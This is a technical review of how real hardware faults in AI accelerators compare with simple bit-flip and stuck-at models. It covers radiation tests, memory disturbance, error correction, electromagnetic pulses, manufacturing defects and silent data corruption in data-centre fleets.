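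At sea level, about 13 high-energy neutrons from cosmic rays pass through each square centimetre every hour, so a small chip might run for centuries without an error. In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022) put Google's Coral, a small tensor processing unit (TPU), in a neutron beam about a billion times as intense, where one hour corresponds to roughly 120,000 years at sea level.

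The result of such a test is a cross section:

σ = number of errors / number of neutrons per cm²

The cross-section σ has the units of an area, and multiplying it by the natural flux gives the natural error rate. For the object detector SSD MobileDet, σ was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ cm², which gives about 710 wrong outputs per billion hours. Only 4.73% of these added, lost, misclassified or badly misplaced an object. That is about 34 serious errors per billion hours, more than three times the strictest road-vehicle limit. For the classifier ResNet-50, the same calculation gives about 220 wrong outputs per billion hours but only 0.24 wrong classifications, and the latter figure is probably based on only a few events.

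The conversion assumes that a single particle causes each error. Two particles hitting during the same run, which would almost never happen in nature, could produce what looks like one multi-bit error. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Several wrong bits at once

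*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that NVIDIA's neutron-beam tests of HBM2 on a graphics processor produced errors in several bits at once. The wrong bits tended to be close together. The paper attributes this to the memory's structure, in which many cells share wires and access circuits, so a disturbance in a shared part can affect all the cells that depend on it. The paper also describes multi-bit errors as a growing share of all DRAM errors.

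Some of the errors in these tests were intermittent because the intense beam had damaged the cells, which natural radiation at ground level would not do. Counting every recurrence as a new particle strike would overestimate the soft-error rate, so the study explains how to recognize these errors and remove them from the results. The damage was more obvious in the tests by Rech Junior and colleagues, whose TPUs stopped working after a few hours at the centre of a reactor beam, probably because of gamma rays.

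Errors in DRAM can also depend on the stored data. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues measured this effect in six HBM2 chips with their protections switched off (*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, 2023). Every tested row had wrong bits, and the worst row had 247 out of 8,192. On average, 0.76% of the bits flipped when 0s and 1s alternated along each row, compared with 0.67% when a row held only 0s or only 1s. Location made a bigger difference, since one part of a chip could have twice the error rate of another.

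A software injector that uses a single bit error rate for the whole memory reproduces neither the effect of the data nor the effect of location. The effect of the data is small enough to ignore in most experiments, but a twofold difference between locations matters more because the layers of a large model occupy many parts of the memory.

### What error correction leaves behind

The grouping of errors matters most in memory with ECC. The usual code, SECDED, stores 64 data bits and 8 check bits, so each protected word has 72 bits. If every bit flips independently with a probability of one in a million, the chances for one word are as follows:

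| Wrong bits in the word | Probability | What SECDED does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Corrects the error |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Reports an error, or "corrects" a fourth bit that was right |

When a word has three wrong bits, the error-correcting code is more likely to make a false correction than to detect the error. In a common version of the code, 128 patterns of mismatched check bits indicate an odd number of errors, and 72 of them match an error in a single bit. About 56% of three-bit errors therefore look like one-bit errors. The hardware then flips a correct bit, and the program receives a word with four wrong bits and no warning.

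If bits flip independently, three flips almost never occur in the same word. But if one particle strike in 1,000 upset three bits of the same word, three-bit errors would be more than a million times as common as in the table. So in DRAM with SECDED, nearly all the undetected wrong weights that reach the network come from errors that the single-flip model excludes. The exceptions are values that were already wrong when the machine wrote them to memory.

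These errors can also be more harmful. Suppose a fault scrambles one byte of a bfloat16 weight. Half the time it is the upper byte, which holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits, and scrambling that byte flips the top exponent bit half the time. The fault therefore has a one in four chance of flipping the top exponent bit, which is the most dangerous one, compared with one in 16 for a random single flip.

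Grouped errors are easier to protect against than the same number of scattered ones, because a designer can fit the error-correcting code to the patterns that occur. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes codes based on the patterns from its beam tests that use no more check bits than SECDED. The best of them reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and the number of uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87.

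Newer memory has stronger error correction inside the chip. According to Ko and colleagues, HBM3 can correct any error within a group of 16 bits, whereas DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers, corrects only one bit. But this correction doesn't cover faults in the shared data lines, the input and output circuits or the vertical connections between the stacked layers. Some failures in the circuits around the memory cells produce 32-bit errors, which are too wide for it to correct.

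### Errors in the processor

ECC has even less effect on faults in the circuits that calculate. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) irradiated an NVIDIA K40 graphics processor with ECC switched on and found that the register receiving an instruction's result sometimes had one wrong bit, sometimes two, and sometimes three or more. Some errors affected a whole warp, a group of 32 threads that carry out the same instruction together. The test lasted about 15 hours on one processor, which was enough to show that these patterns occur but not to measure precisely how often.

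Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the same processor and a newer one, the V100, while the processors ran image networks. In some configurations, up to 61% of the errors in a network's output changed its classification or detections. ECC could reduce the total number of errors by a factor of ten, but it could not reduce the serious errors that came from unprotected parts of the chip.

They then tried to reproduce the beam results in software with four kinds of fault:

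- one flipped bit in the result of one instruction
- a random value in place of that result
- random values in all 32 threads of a warp
- zeros in all 32 threads

For the object detector YOLOv3, the rate of wrong detections in the beam was 8.66 times the rate with single bit flips. The more complex faults came very close to the beam result. The difference arises partly because a single random flip in a float32 value hits the top exponent bit one time in 32, whereas a random 32-bit pattern has a 1 there half the time, so among 32 random values a few are almost certain to be enormous.

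To save time, the group injected faults only into images that had already led to wrong detections in the beam. These images are probably more fragile than average. If so, single flips miss even more than the factor of 8.66 suggests, and the close match for the complex faults is less convincing than it looks.

Many particle strikes crash the program. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and Cazzaniga (2021), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, identify attempts to use an invalid memory address as one of the likelier causes. ECC prevented up to 92% of these crashes on the older processor generation and up to 98% on the newer one, but more programs failed at launch with it.

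### Error patterns in Google's TPUs

The Coral TPU calculates in 8-bit integers, and its errors were much milder than those of graphics processors. Rech Junior and colleagues ran single convolutions in the beam and compared every output value with the correct one. Between 52% and 74% of the errors affected only one value, depending on the type and size of the convolution. The rest affected a rectangular block, scattered values or, least often, a single row or column. Errors in graphics processors more often affect several values. The researchers attribute this to matrix multiplication, which takes a long series of instructions on a graphics processor, while the TPU uses one instruction and a systolic array.

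In 91% of the errors, the wrong value differed from the correct one by exactly 1. If the faults had flipped a random bit of an 8-bit output, only one error in eight would have been that small. A standard injector that flips output bits at random would therefore overestimate the damage on this chip. On graphics processors, single flips underestimate it.

Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) later exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, and report in *Thinking Inside the Box* that faults affect rectangular regions of a layer's output. This doesn't fit easily with the earlier finding that most errors affect one value. The workload may explain part of the difference, because a full network layer applies many filters to the same input, which gives an error more ways to spread.

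Coelho and colleagues built these patterns into TPU-FI, a software injector that Sadati Seyedmahaleh also describes. Its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average, far better than the 8.66-fold error of single flips on graphics processors. However, the group used beam results to tune the tool, so the agreement is not a fully independent test. In six million software injections, convolutional and fully connected layers were the most vulnerable. How an error spread also depended on the input, especially in networks with attention.

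### Weak cells at low voltage

Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves power but slows its circuits, and below a certain voltage some memory cells no longer respond in time. Yüksel and colleagues used measurements of the on-chip SRAM in commercial FPGAs, taken as the voltage fell in small steps. Nearly the same cells failed each time, but the weak cells differed even between two boards of the same model.

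These faults stay in one place, like stuck bits, but are intermittent because they appear only below a certain voltage, so neither basic model fits them perfectly. They also form clusters. At the lowest working voltage, one board had 23,706 faulty bits, or 0.07% of its SRAM, all in about a tenth of the memory blocks. The error rate in those blocks was therefore about 0.7%.

To see how much the positions matter, Yüksel and colleagues applied the measured fault maps to the weights of two small image classifiers and repeated the test with random faults. They also tested MoRS, their own model, which imitates the measured spacing of the faults. The table lists how far the accuracy with each artificial map was from the accuracy with the measured map:

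| Network and weight format | Random faults | MoRS |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, float32, lowest voltage | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| LeNet-5, FP16, largest difference | 9.1 points | 4.5 points |
| LeNet-5, 8-bit fixed-point, 0.56 V | 23 points | 4 points |
| LeNet-5, 4-bit fixed-point, 0.55 V | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| cuda-convnet, float32, lowest voltage | 10 points | 6 points |

The random faults in this comparison were more realistic than those in most software experiments, because Yüksel and colleagues matched both the number of faulty bits and the number of faulty blocks. The differences of up to 23 points therefore come only from how the faults were arranged within the blocks. An injector that scattered the faults over the whole memory could well produce larger differences.

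The large difference for 8-bit weights may come from the spacing of the faults. Each row of a block holds 16 bits, and faulty rows most often had two faulty cells, typically eight cells apart. When a row stores two 8-bit weights, faults with this spacing hit the same bit position in both weights, which random faults would seldom do. If that position is the top bit, both weights get their largest possible error.

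Using fewer bits also reduced the accuracy loss. At the lowest voltage, the 8-bit LeNet-5 fell from 82.8% accuracy to 14%, while the 4-bit version fell from 74.8% to about 62%. The 4-bit version occupies half as many memory blocks, and a flip changes its weights by less because its format has fewer integer bits.

Yüksel and colleagues inverted the stored bit in every faulty cell. If a weak cell instead tends to return the same value whatever it stores, it behaves like a stuck bit, and many of these faults would be masked because the stored bit already has that value. Their experiment is therefore a good test of where faults occur but a weaker test of what faulty cells return.

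### Electromagnetic pulses

A short electromagnetic pulse can disturb a chip without physical contact. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used pulses to corrupt network weights stored in a 4-megabyte SRAM chip without ECC, then ran the networks with those weights on an ordinary graphics processor. At the most sensitive spot, one pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. The pattern of damage repeated at regular intervals through the memory and was the same on different days, even after they switched the chip off and on again.

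They corrupted one section of each network's weights at a time. The table lists the resulting accuracy for some of the networks:

| Network and format | Normal accuracy | First section | Middle section | Last section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, float32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
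| ResNet-50, INT4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

Integer weights resist pulses better partly because their values are bounded, as Breier and colleagues conclude, and partly because of how this chip failed. The pulse often set all eight bits of a byte to 1, or all but the lowest. In float32, four bytes of the first kind form NaN, and four of the second form about −1.7 × 10³⁸. In INT8, the same bytes are −1 and −2, which are so small relative to the maximum of 127 that the fault has almost the same effect as setting the weight to zero. In INT4, −1 and −2 are much larger relative to the maximum of 7, which may be why INT4 did worse. A chip whose bytes failed in a different pattern could cause much more damage to INT8 weights.

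One section was about 3% of the INT8 version of VGG-11 but about 14% of ResNet-50, so the results for the two networks are hard to compare.

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* reports pulse tests on a complete accelerator as it classified images. Each network received one pulse in each of 256 trials, with these results:

| Network | Almost no change | Small change in accuracy | Collapse until reload | Device failure |
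|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% for every later image, and the device gave no error signal. Reloading the model always restored normal accuracy. Pulses had similar effects when the model was loaded but idle, so checking the weights only at loading would miss the fault.

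The collapses look like the lasting effect of flipped bits in memory, but the researchers could not tell whether the pulse had changed weights, instructions or the accelerator's settings. They examined the outputs in 22 of the ResNet-50 collapses. In 12, some outputs reached the limits of the number format and the network assigned every image to the same class. In the other 10, the outputs stayed in their normal range, but the network assigned the images to about 350 classes instead of the usual 640.

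A collapse rate of 19% to 31% is far higher than the few percent in most single-flip experiments, but the researchers deliberately chose a sensitive spot. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random places before the network ran, only three caused a clear collapse. They used only one device.

Pulses and similar disturbances can also change the instructions a processor carries out. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) examines such faults in an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a neural network. Some produced patterns of wrong layer outputs regular enough for a network to learn during training, whereas independent random flips would produce a different pattern each time.

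### Natural rates and the exact place of a fault

Pulse tests can't give a natural error rate, because nobody knows how often a comparable disturbance happens in normal use. Low-voltage tests give a rate only for the chosen chip, voltage and temperature. Beam test results can be converted to a natural error rate, but the accuracy depends on how closely the beam matches the natural environment. For example, Rech Junior and colleagues give no natural rate for slow neutrons, because the number of these neutrons depends on the chip's surroundings.

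*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports proton-beam tests of a TPU with its HBM. The heatsinks were left on so that the chip could run at full power, but the metal slowed the protons by varying amounts, so they reached the silicon with a range of energies. The beam hit the processor and the memory together. To help separate the effects on each, the researchers ran one test that mainly used the memory and another that mainly used the arithmetic units.

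Narrowing the beam doesn't always identify which part failed. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) used a narrow and a wide proton beam on a circuit board, but even the narrow one may have hit the main memory. The wide-beam runs all came last, after the board had already absorbed radiation. The researchers saved neither the intermediate tensors nor checksums of the model's memory, so they could not trace a wrong answer to a particular weight.

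Better records help researchers identify the original fault, but some ambiguity remains. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a neutron test of a spiking network on an FPGA in which the researchers could read the circuit's whole internal state. They still could not easily distinguish a particle that hit a memory cell from one that caused a brief pulse in the logic, because a stored pulse also produces one or more wrong bits. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) combines neutron and proton tests of TPUs with hardware simulation to trace wrong predictions back to their likely origin. Researchers must still infer that origin, because different faults can leave the same wrong values.

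## Defects in manufactured chips compared with the stuck-at model

A manufacturing defect stays in the chip, so engineers can test the same defective chip thousands of times and compare its outputs with those of a simulated chip that has a stuck-at fault. A Stanford University group did this with two purpose-built chips, Murphy and ELF35. Most of the defects did not behave like stuck-at faults, but tests designed to find stuck-at faults still detected most of the defective chips.

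### The Murphy and ELF35 chips

*ELF-Murphy Data on Defects and Test Sets* (McCluskey et al., 2004) compares defects in manufactured chips with the stuck-at model. *Diagnosis of Resistive-Open and Stuck-Open Defects in Digital CMOS ICs* (Li and McCluskey, 2005) diagnoses some of the same chips and explains how such a comparison works. The tester records every input pattern that produces a wrong output, and which output pins are wrong. A simulator produces the same kind of list for each possible fault. A fault is a perfect match if its simulated list contains all the observed failures and no others.

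| | Murphy | ELF35 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 0.7 micrometres | 0.35 micrometres |
| Defective units | 116 chips | 324 cores |
| Behaved like a single stuck-at fault | 41 (35%) | 15 (5%) |
| Answers depended on the order of the inputs | About 42% | About 42% |
| Answers also depended on speed | About a third | About a third |

By subtraction, roughly a quarter of the Murphy chips and half of the ELF35 cores produced the same wrong outputs regardless of test order, but no single stuck-at fault would produce those outputs. Bridges between wires or several simultaneous faults could explain them.

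The gap between 35% and 5% is too large to be due to chance. It fits Schat's remark in *On the Relationship between Stuck-At Fault Coverage and Transition fault Coverage* that the share of stuck-at faults falls as features shrink. But the two chips also contained different circuits, so this comparison alone can't establish a trend.

The 42% matters more for neural networks. A stuck-at fault always turns the same correct number into the same wrong number, and no fixed mapping like this can describe a defect whose output depends on previous inputs.

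### A transistor that never switches on

In CMOS, the technology of both chips, each logic gate has one group of transistors that can connect its output to the positive supply and another that can connect it to ground. For any input, a working gate switches on only one of the two groups. In the two-input NAND gate described earlier, one pull-up transistor conducts when A is 0 and another when B is 0. Suppose the first of these never conducts, which engineers call a stuck-open fault:

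| A | B | Correct output | Pull-up transistor for A stuck open | A stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **Previous output** | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When A is 0 and B is 1, nothing drives the output, so it keeps whatever charge it had. If the previous inputs were both 1, the output stays at 0, which is wrong. If the previous inputs were 1 and 0, the output stays at 1 and the fault is masked.

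The charge can last for seconds. Soden, Treece and colleagues (1988), in *CMOS IC Stuck-Open Faults*, examined two read-only memory chips with broken metal connections in the circuits that select a row. In one, a row that should have switched off stayed on for about six seconds. Both chips passed when the tester read the addresses in sequence, and failed only when it read every address just before and just after every other address.

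Eleven of the defective Murphy chips failed in ways that depended on the order of the inputs but not on speed. Li and McCluskey matched seven of them perfectly to one stuck-open transistor each. Two more seemed to have a stuck-open transistor and at least one stuck-at fault, and the last two had no match. The group also found stuck-open transistors in three ELF35 chips, one in a squaring circuit and two in multipliers, which are the circuits that neural networks use most. Both multipliers had a second fault. Four of the 12 chips linked to stuck-open transistors had more than one fault, whereas fault simulations usually assume exactly one.

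One Murphy chip also failed when inputs A and B of its faulty NAND gate changed from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, which should have left the output at 1. Li and McCluskey suspected that B rose slightly before A fell, so both inputs were briefly 1, long enough to drain the output. They checked this by changing one input at a time. The chip failed when the inputs passed through 1 and 1, and worked when they passed through 0 and 0. A tiny difference in when the inputs change, harmless in a working gate, can therefore determine whether a defect causes an error.

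### A connection that is only slow

A wire that is too thin, or a badly formed contact, still carries a signal but has a higher resistance, so the voltage at the far end changes more slowly. Li and McCluskey traced one Murphy chip's errors to a probable defect of this kind. The defective chip needed 23 nanoseconds to produce its answer, compared with 14 for a good chip, so it failed with a clock period of 14 nanoseconds and passed with 28.

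According to Fritzemeier and colleagues, a completely broken connection also usually behaves like a slow connection rather than a stuck one, because a CMOS input responds to voltage, not current, and a disconnected input picks up voltage from nearby signals. Chips with such breaks have run at several megahertz.

If the clock ticks before the new bit arrives, the next register stores the old bit. Suppose a multiplier produces the float32 values in the first column, one after another, and the wire for bit 25 is defective:

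| Correct product | Bit 25 slow to rise | Bit 25 slow to fall | Bit 25 stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | **0.05** | 0.8 | **0.05** |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.05** |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.8** | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow wire causes an error only when the bit has to change in the slow direction. An injector could imitate this with the mask m used earlier. If y is the bit pattern of the new product and y′ that of the previous one, the result is

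- slow to rise: y AND (y′ OR NOT m)
- slow to fall: y OR (y′ AND m)

This is still a simplification, because a real multiplier's outputs can change several times before they settle. The injector also needs the order in which the chip calculates the products, whereas a program that only alters weights does not.

A slow wire and a wire stuck at 1 differ most in their effects at the top exponent bit, bit 30. If all the products are smaller than 2 in magnitude, bit 30 is always 0, so a slow wire causes no error, while a wire stuck at 1 corrupts nearly every product. A slow wire can cause an error when consecutive products are on opposite sides of 2. For example, if 0.05 follows 3 and bit 30 is slow to change from 1 to 0, the register stores 1.7 × 10³⁷ instead of 0.05.

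### Two wires that touch

A bridge is an unwanted connection between two wires. In the simplest models, both wires carry either the AND or the OR of the two intended bits. In practice, the result depends on which transistors drive their wire more strongly.

A bridge between the wires for bits 30 and 29 of a float32 weight usually has the same effect as a stuck bit, because bit 30 is 0 and bit 29 is 1 in an ordinary weight. An OR bridge sets both to 1, as if bit 30 were stuck at 1, and turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷. An AND bridge sets both to 0, as if bit 29 were stuck at 0. The stuck-at model would fail only for unusual values. For example, an OR bridge leaves a pruned weight at 0, but bit 30 stuck at 1 would turn it into 2. For two wires whose bits vary more from weight to weight, such as 25 and 24, a stuck bit would approximate the bridge less accurately.

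Bridges can also make a circuit's output depend on the order in which its inputs are applied. Li and McCluskey give the example of an AND gate whose output is bridged to its input A. In the OR model, the output keeps its previous value when A is 0 and B is 1. In the AND model, once the output has been 0 it can never return to 1, so the gate behaves as if its output were stuck at 0.

A wire that touches a supply line instead of another signal may really be stuck. Fritzemeier and colleagues consider this the only kind of CMOS defect that the stuck-at model describes accurately, and only if the connection's resistance is low enough for it to overpower the gate's transistors. They base this on more than 15 years of making and analysing chips at Sandia National Laboratories.

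### Why stuck-at tests work anyway

Most of the defective chips in the Stanford experiments failed every set of tests. Test sets with higher stuck-at coverage (the share of all possible single stuck-at faults that a set would detect) missed fewer defective chips. Soden and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Woodhall and others on 4,552 chips. Forty-four had stuck-open faults, and a test set with complete stuck-at coverage detected 40 of them.

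In the NAND gate, a test for A stuck at 1 sets A to 0 and B to 1. The same inputs detect the stuck-open transistor, but only if the output was 0 beforehand. If the gate's previous inputs were random, the output would have been 0 one time in four, so a single test would miss the defect 75% of the time, while 15 independent tests would all miss it only 1.3% of the time. In the Murphy experiment, test sets that detected every stuck-at fault at least 15 times were among the most effective.

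Schat proves that if every single stuck-at fault in a block of logic is detectable, a test can also be constructed for every slow transition that could cause an error in normal use. The proof relies on each stuck-at test putting a node in a state where its value is visible. If normal operation can reach that state from one in which the node had the opposite value, the two states together test the transition. Otherwise, the slow transition can't cause an error in normal use.

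The guarantee requires exactly 100% coverage, which Schat says real chips rarely reach. In a deliberately extreme example, one badly designed cell leaves a circuit with nearly 100% stuck-at coverage but no coverage of slow transitions. Even at 100%, the proof shows only that suitable tests exist, so the original stuck-at tests may still miss a slow wire.

Treating stuck-at coverage as coverage of real defects can therefore be costly. Fritzemeier and colleagues discuss a standard formula for the share of shipped chips that are defective:

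1 − Y^(1 − T)

Y is the share of chips manufactured without a defect, and T is the test coverage. With Y = 90% and T = 99%, about 1,050 shipped chips per million are defective. If the tests catch 99% of stuck-at faults but only 95% of real defects, about 5,250 per million are defective.

### Newer chips

The features of the Murphy and ELF35 chips are 10 to 20 times larger than those of a 32-nanometre processor, which is no longer new either. *Cell-aware* tests target bridges and breaks inside each logic cell, whereas stuck-at tests target only faults at the cell's inputs and outputs. *Cell-aware Production test results from a 32-nm notebook processor* describes tests that covered 1,900 cell types and found defects that caused fixed errors, long delays and short delays.

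Electronic Design reports that, among 800,000 parts, the new tests caught 699 (885 per million) that had passed both the stuck-at tests and the tests for slow transitions. Tests at low speed found 231 of them and tests at full speed found 609, with some overlap. The manufacturer packaged 446 of the 699, and all of these passed the usual final test. A system-level test, which checks the whole processor by running programs on it, then confirmed a defective core in 72% of the parts that only the new tests had caught. These figures leave out the chips that the older tests had already caught, so they can't be used to calculate the share of all defects that behaved like stuck-at faults.

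*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) studied processors that had passed manufacturing tests and were in use at Google. Its tool runs an instruction twice with the same inputs and compares the results. The tool exposed 100 defective servers. Only one produced its errors when tested with a single instruction. On the others, the errors appeared only with longer sequences, and in some cases only with a whole program. The preceding instructions predicted errors better than the input values did. The same defect could affect several kinds of instruction, at rates that differed by up to a factor of a million.

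The Google and Stanford samples are not comparable, although the Google result looks even worse for the stuck-at model. Manufacturing tests had already removed the defects that are easiest to find, and a tool that compares two runs can't detect an instruction that gives the same wrong answer every time. The Google sample is still more relevant to the faults a network will meet in service. The better stuck-at tests work, the fewer stuck-at defects remain among the chips that escape testing. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) puts these escapes at about 5,000 chips per million.

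### Memory cells and arithmetic

A stuck bit is a better description of a defect in memory, because a memory cell is supposed to hold one value and a strong defect can prevent it from changing. Cardoso Medeiros, Fieback and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-to-Detect Fault Analysis in FinFET SRAMs*, simulated unwanted resistances in a 14-nanometre SRAM cell, from a perfect short circuit to an almost complete break. Strong defects tended to produce definite wrong values. Weaker ones had less predictable effects:

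| Fault in the cell | What the network reads | Closest simple model |
|---|---|---|
| It can't change from 0 to 1 | 0, once the cell has held a 0 | Stuck-at-0 |
| Reading a 1 changes it to 0 | 0 on later reads | A bit flip after every write |
| It loses its value after a while | The right value, then the wrong one | A bit flip after every write |
| Its signal is too weak to read reliably | Sometimes the right value | Neither |

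Of the 24 defects, 22 caused at least one fault that ordinary reads and writes might not reveal, and eight caused only such faults. Some of these faults reduced the cell's safety margins or increased its power use without changing the stored value. The simulation counts types of defect, not defective chips, so it doesn't show how often each fault occurs in production.

Even a true stuck-at fault in arithmetic or control logic may not act like a stuck bit in a number. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a small processor in which the signal that an instruction's first input is ready was stuck at 1. When the processor ran the same multiplication twice in a row, the first started too early and used 0 in place of its first input, but the second gave the right answer. A stuck bit in either input or in the product would have given the same result both times.

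A stuck weight bit is a reasonable prediction of what a strong defect does in unprotected memory, as long as the weight stays in the same cell. For other defects, it is better used to test how the network responds to a particular wrong value, since that response is the same whether a stuck cell, a bridge or a slow wire produced the value. The test doesn't show how often the value would appear or which other values would be wrong at the same time. Simulating the chip provides some of this information, but only for the kinds of fault that the simulation includes.

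## Errors recorded in working data centres

Data-centre operators run hundreds of thousands of chips for years, so their records include faults too rare for a laboratory to collect in large numbers. Most of the faults they describe recur intermittently in the same chip or the same part of a memory. Neither the bit-flip nor the stuck-at model fits this behaviour, because a bit flip does not recur by itself and a stuck bit is permanent.

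### Defective chips in Google's fleet

The estimate of 5,000 test escapes per million is based on the chips that vendors replace for Google, about one in 200. Mitra and colleagues compare it with an industry target of 100 to 500 per million. They estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms and was not clearly lower in newer generations. These figures are lower limits because further testing kept finding more defective chips.

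To measure how often such a chip makes an error, the group added checks to thousands of training jobs on machine-learning accelerators they knew to be defective. The checks covered 1% of the running time. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. Defective CPUs running test programs had a similar median of 820,000.

A stuck bit would normally cause far more errors than were measured. A multiplier running at a billion cycles per second produces about 4 × 10¹⁵ products in 1,090 hours, and a large share of them would be wrong if an ordinary output bit were stuck. A stuck-at fault could cause so few errors only if the chip hardly ever used the faulty circuit, or if later steps masked nearly all the wrong products.

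The bit-flip model fails in the opposite way. A particle strike leaves no damage, so a chip that has just had one is no more likely than its neighbours to have another, but Mitra and colleagues confirmed that the wrong outputs recur on the same chips. These wrong outputs are also much more frequent than soft errors. In the neutron tests described earlier, Google's small Coral TPU had a natural rate of about 710 wrong outputs per billion hours, roughly 1,300 times lower than the rate in data centres, although a larger chip would have more soft errors.

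The same program doesn't fail every time it runs on a defective chip. Mitra and colleagues attribute this to the chip's internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature, which differ from run to run.

Averaged over the whole fleet, the rates of soft errors and errors from defects are much closer. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each defective chip makes errors at the median rate, the fleet produces about 900 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, close to the Coral's soft-error rate. An injector could reproduce that average with random flips, but it would spread them over all the chips, whereas the errors from defects all come from one chip in 1,000.

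### What triggers a processor's errors

Meta and Google first described these faults in ordinary processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes the errors as data-dependent and hard to debug. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports short-lived calculation errors in processors that had passed their manufacturing tests. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Boyle, Vunnam and colleagues, 2022) reports that a defect at Meta can cause anything from one flipped bit to a program carrying out the wrong instructions, and lists temperature and age among the factors that trigger the errors.

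The most detailed figures come from Alibaba. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (2024), tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 361 per million silently corrupted data. The rate ranged from 8 to 929 per million across processor designs. About half of the faulty processors had only one defective core, and the rest had defects in every core. Even within one processor, the cores' failure rates could differ by several orders of magnitude.

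Some defects affected particular instructions. One processor gave wrong results for an instruction that multiplies and adds several numbers at once, an operation that neural networks use constantly. In two others, the defective instruction was probably one that computes the arctangent. Programs that used a defective instruction didn't always fail. On one processor, seven test programs used the same defective instruction, and only two failed. Some errors appeared only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

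Wang and colleagues examined 30 of the faulty processors closely. Twenty-one calculated wrong results. The other nine failed to keep data consistent, for example between the caches of different cores, so one part of a program could read a value that another part had already replaced. Stuck-at and bit-flip models of a weight do not represent this second kind of fault, because every bit of the old value was correct before it was replaced.

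Vavelidou and colleagues dispute part of the Alibaba analysis, in which Wang and colleagues identified some suspect instructions by counting how often each test program used them. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a defective instruction is more likely to fail when a program uses it heavily. In 13 of 22 cases in Google's data, however, the program that exposed the defect was not the one that used the failing instruction most.

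The Google data also show that the values in a calculation do not fully explain its errors. When Vavelidou and colleagues repeatedly ran the same program with the same inputs on one server, the first error appeared after anything from a few seconds to almost an hour. However, the only server that failed single-instruction tests did so in every run when it repeated a multiplication with the original inputs, so data-dependent defects of the kind Meta describes evidently exist.

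On the 14 servers that the group tested most thoroughly, 24% of the detected errors consisted of two different wrong answers from the same instruction, which a stuck bit in the result could not produce. The tool misses errors that repeat identically, but it seems to miss few this way. The main test programs also had built-in checks that can in principle find such errors, and of the 95 servers that failed either the tool's check or the built-in ones, only six failed the built-in checks alone.

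### Which bits were wrong

Wang and colleagues compared each wrong result with the correct one, bit by bit. Different combinations of processor and test program gave four patterns:

| Where the wrong bits were | Suggested causes |
|---|---|
| Mostly at the low end | Circuits too slow for the clock; more complex processing of the fraction bits |
| Mostly in the middle | Unclear, but earlier work on registers found the same pattern |
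| At a few fixed positions | A defect that affects only those bits |
| Spread evenly | Hashing, which spreads any error; faults that set all bits to the same value |

Errors often recurred in the same bit positions, even outside the third group. The researchers counted a set of wrong bits as a repeat if it made up more than 5% of the errors for one combination of processor and program. Repeats accounted for more than half of the errors in 59% of the combinations they plotted. Between 72% and 98% of the repeats involved a single wrong bit, depending on the data type. Errors that were not repeats more often involved several wrong bits.

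An error that recurs at the same bit position is consistent with either a bit that sometimes sticks or a circuit that sometimes inverts a bit. Wang and colleagues identified repeats by taking the XOR of the correct and faulty results, which gives the positions of the wrong bits but not the direction of the change. A faulty bit that always ended up as 1, or always as 0, would suggest sticking.

In floating-point numbers, most of the wrong bits were in the fraction. Random flips in a float32 number would also land there 72% of the time, because 23 of its 32 bits are fraction bits. Errors in the most significant bits were rare, which matters more because changes to the top exponent bit cause most of the damage to a float32 network. If accelerators fail in the same way, experiments with uniformly random flips overstate how often a defect is serious. But these errors came from CPUs running test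 programs, and some defective accelerators have produced very large errors.

### Language models trained on defective machines

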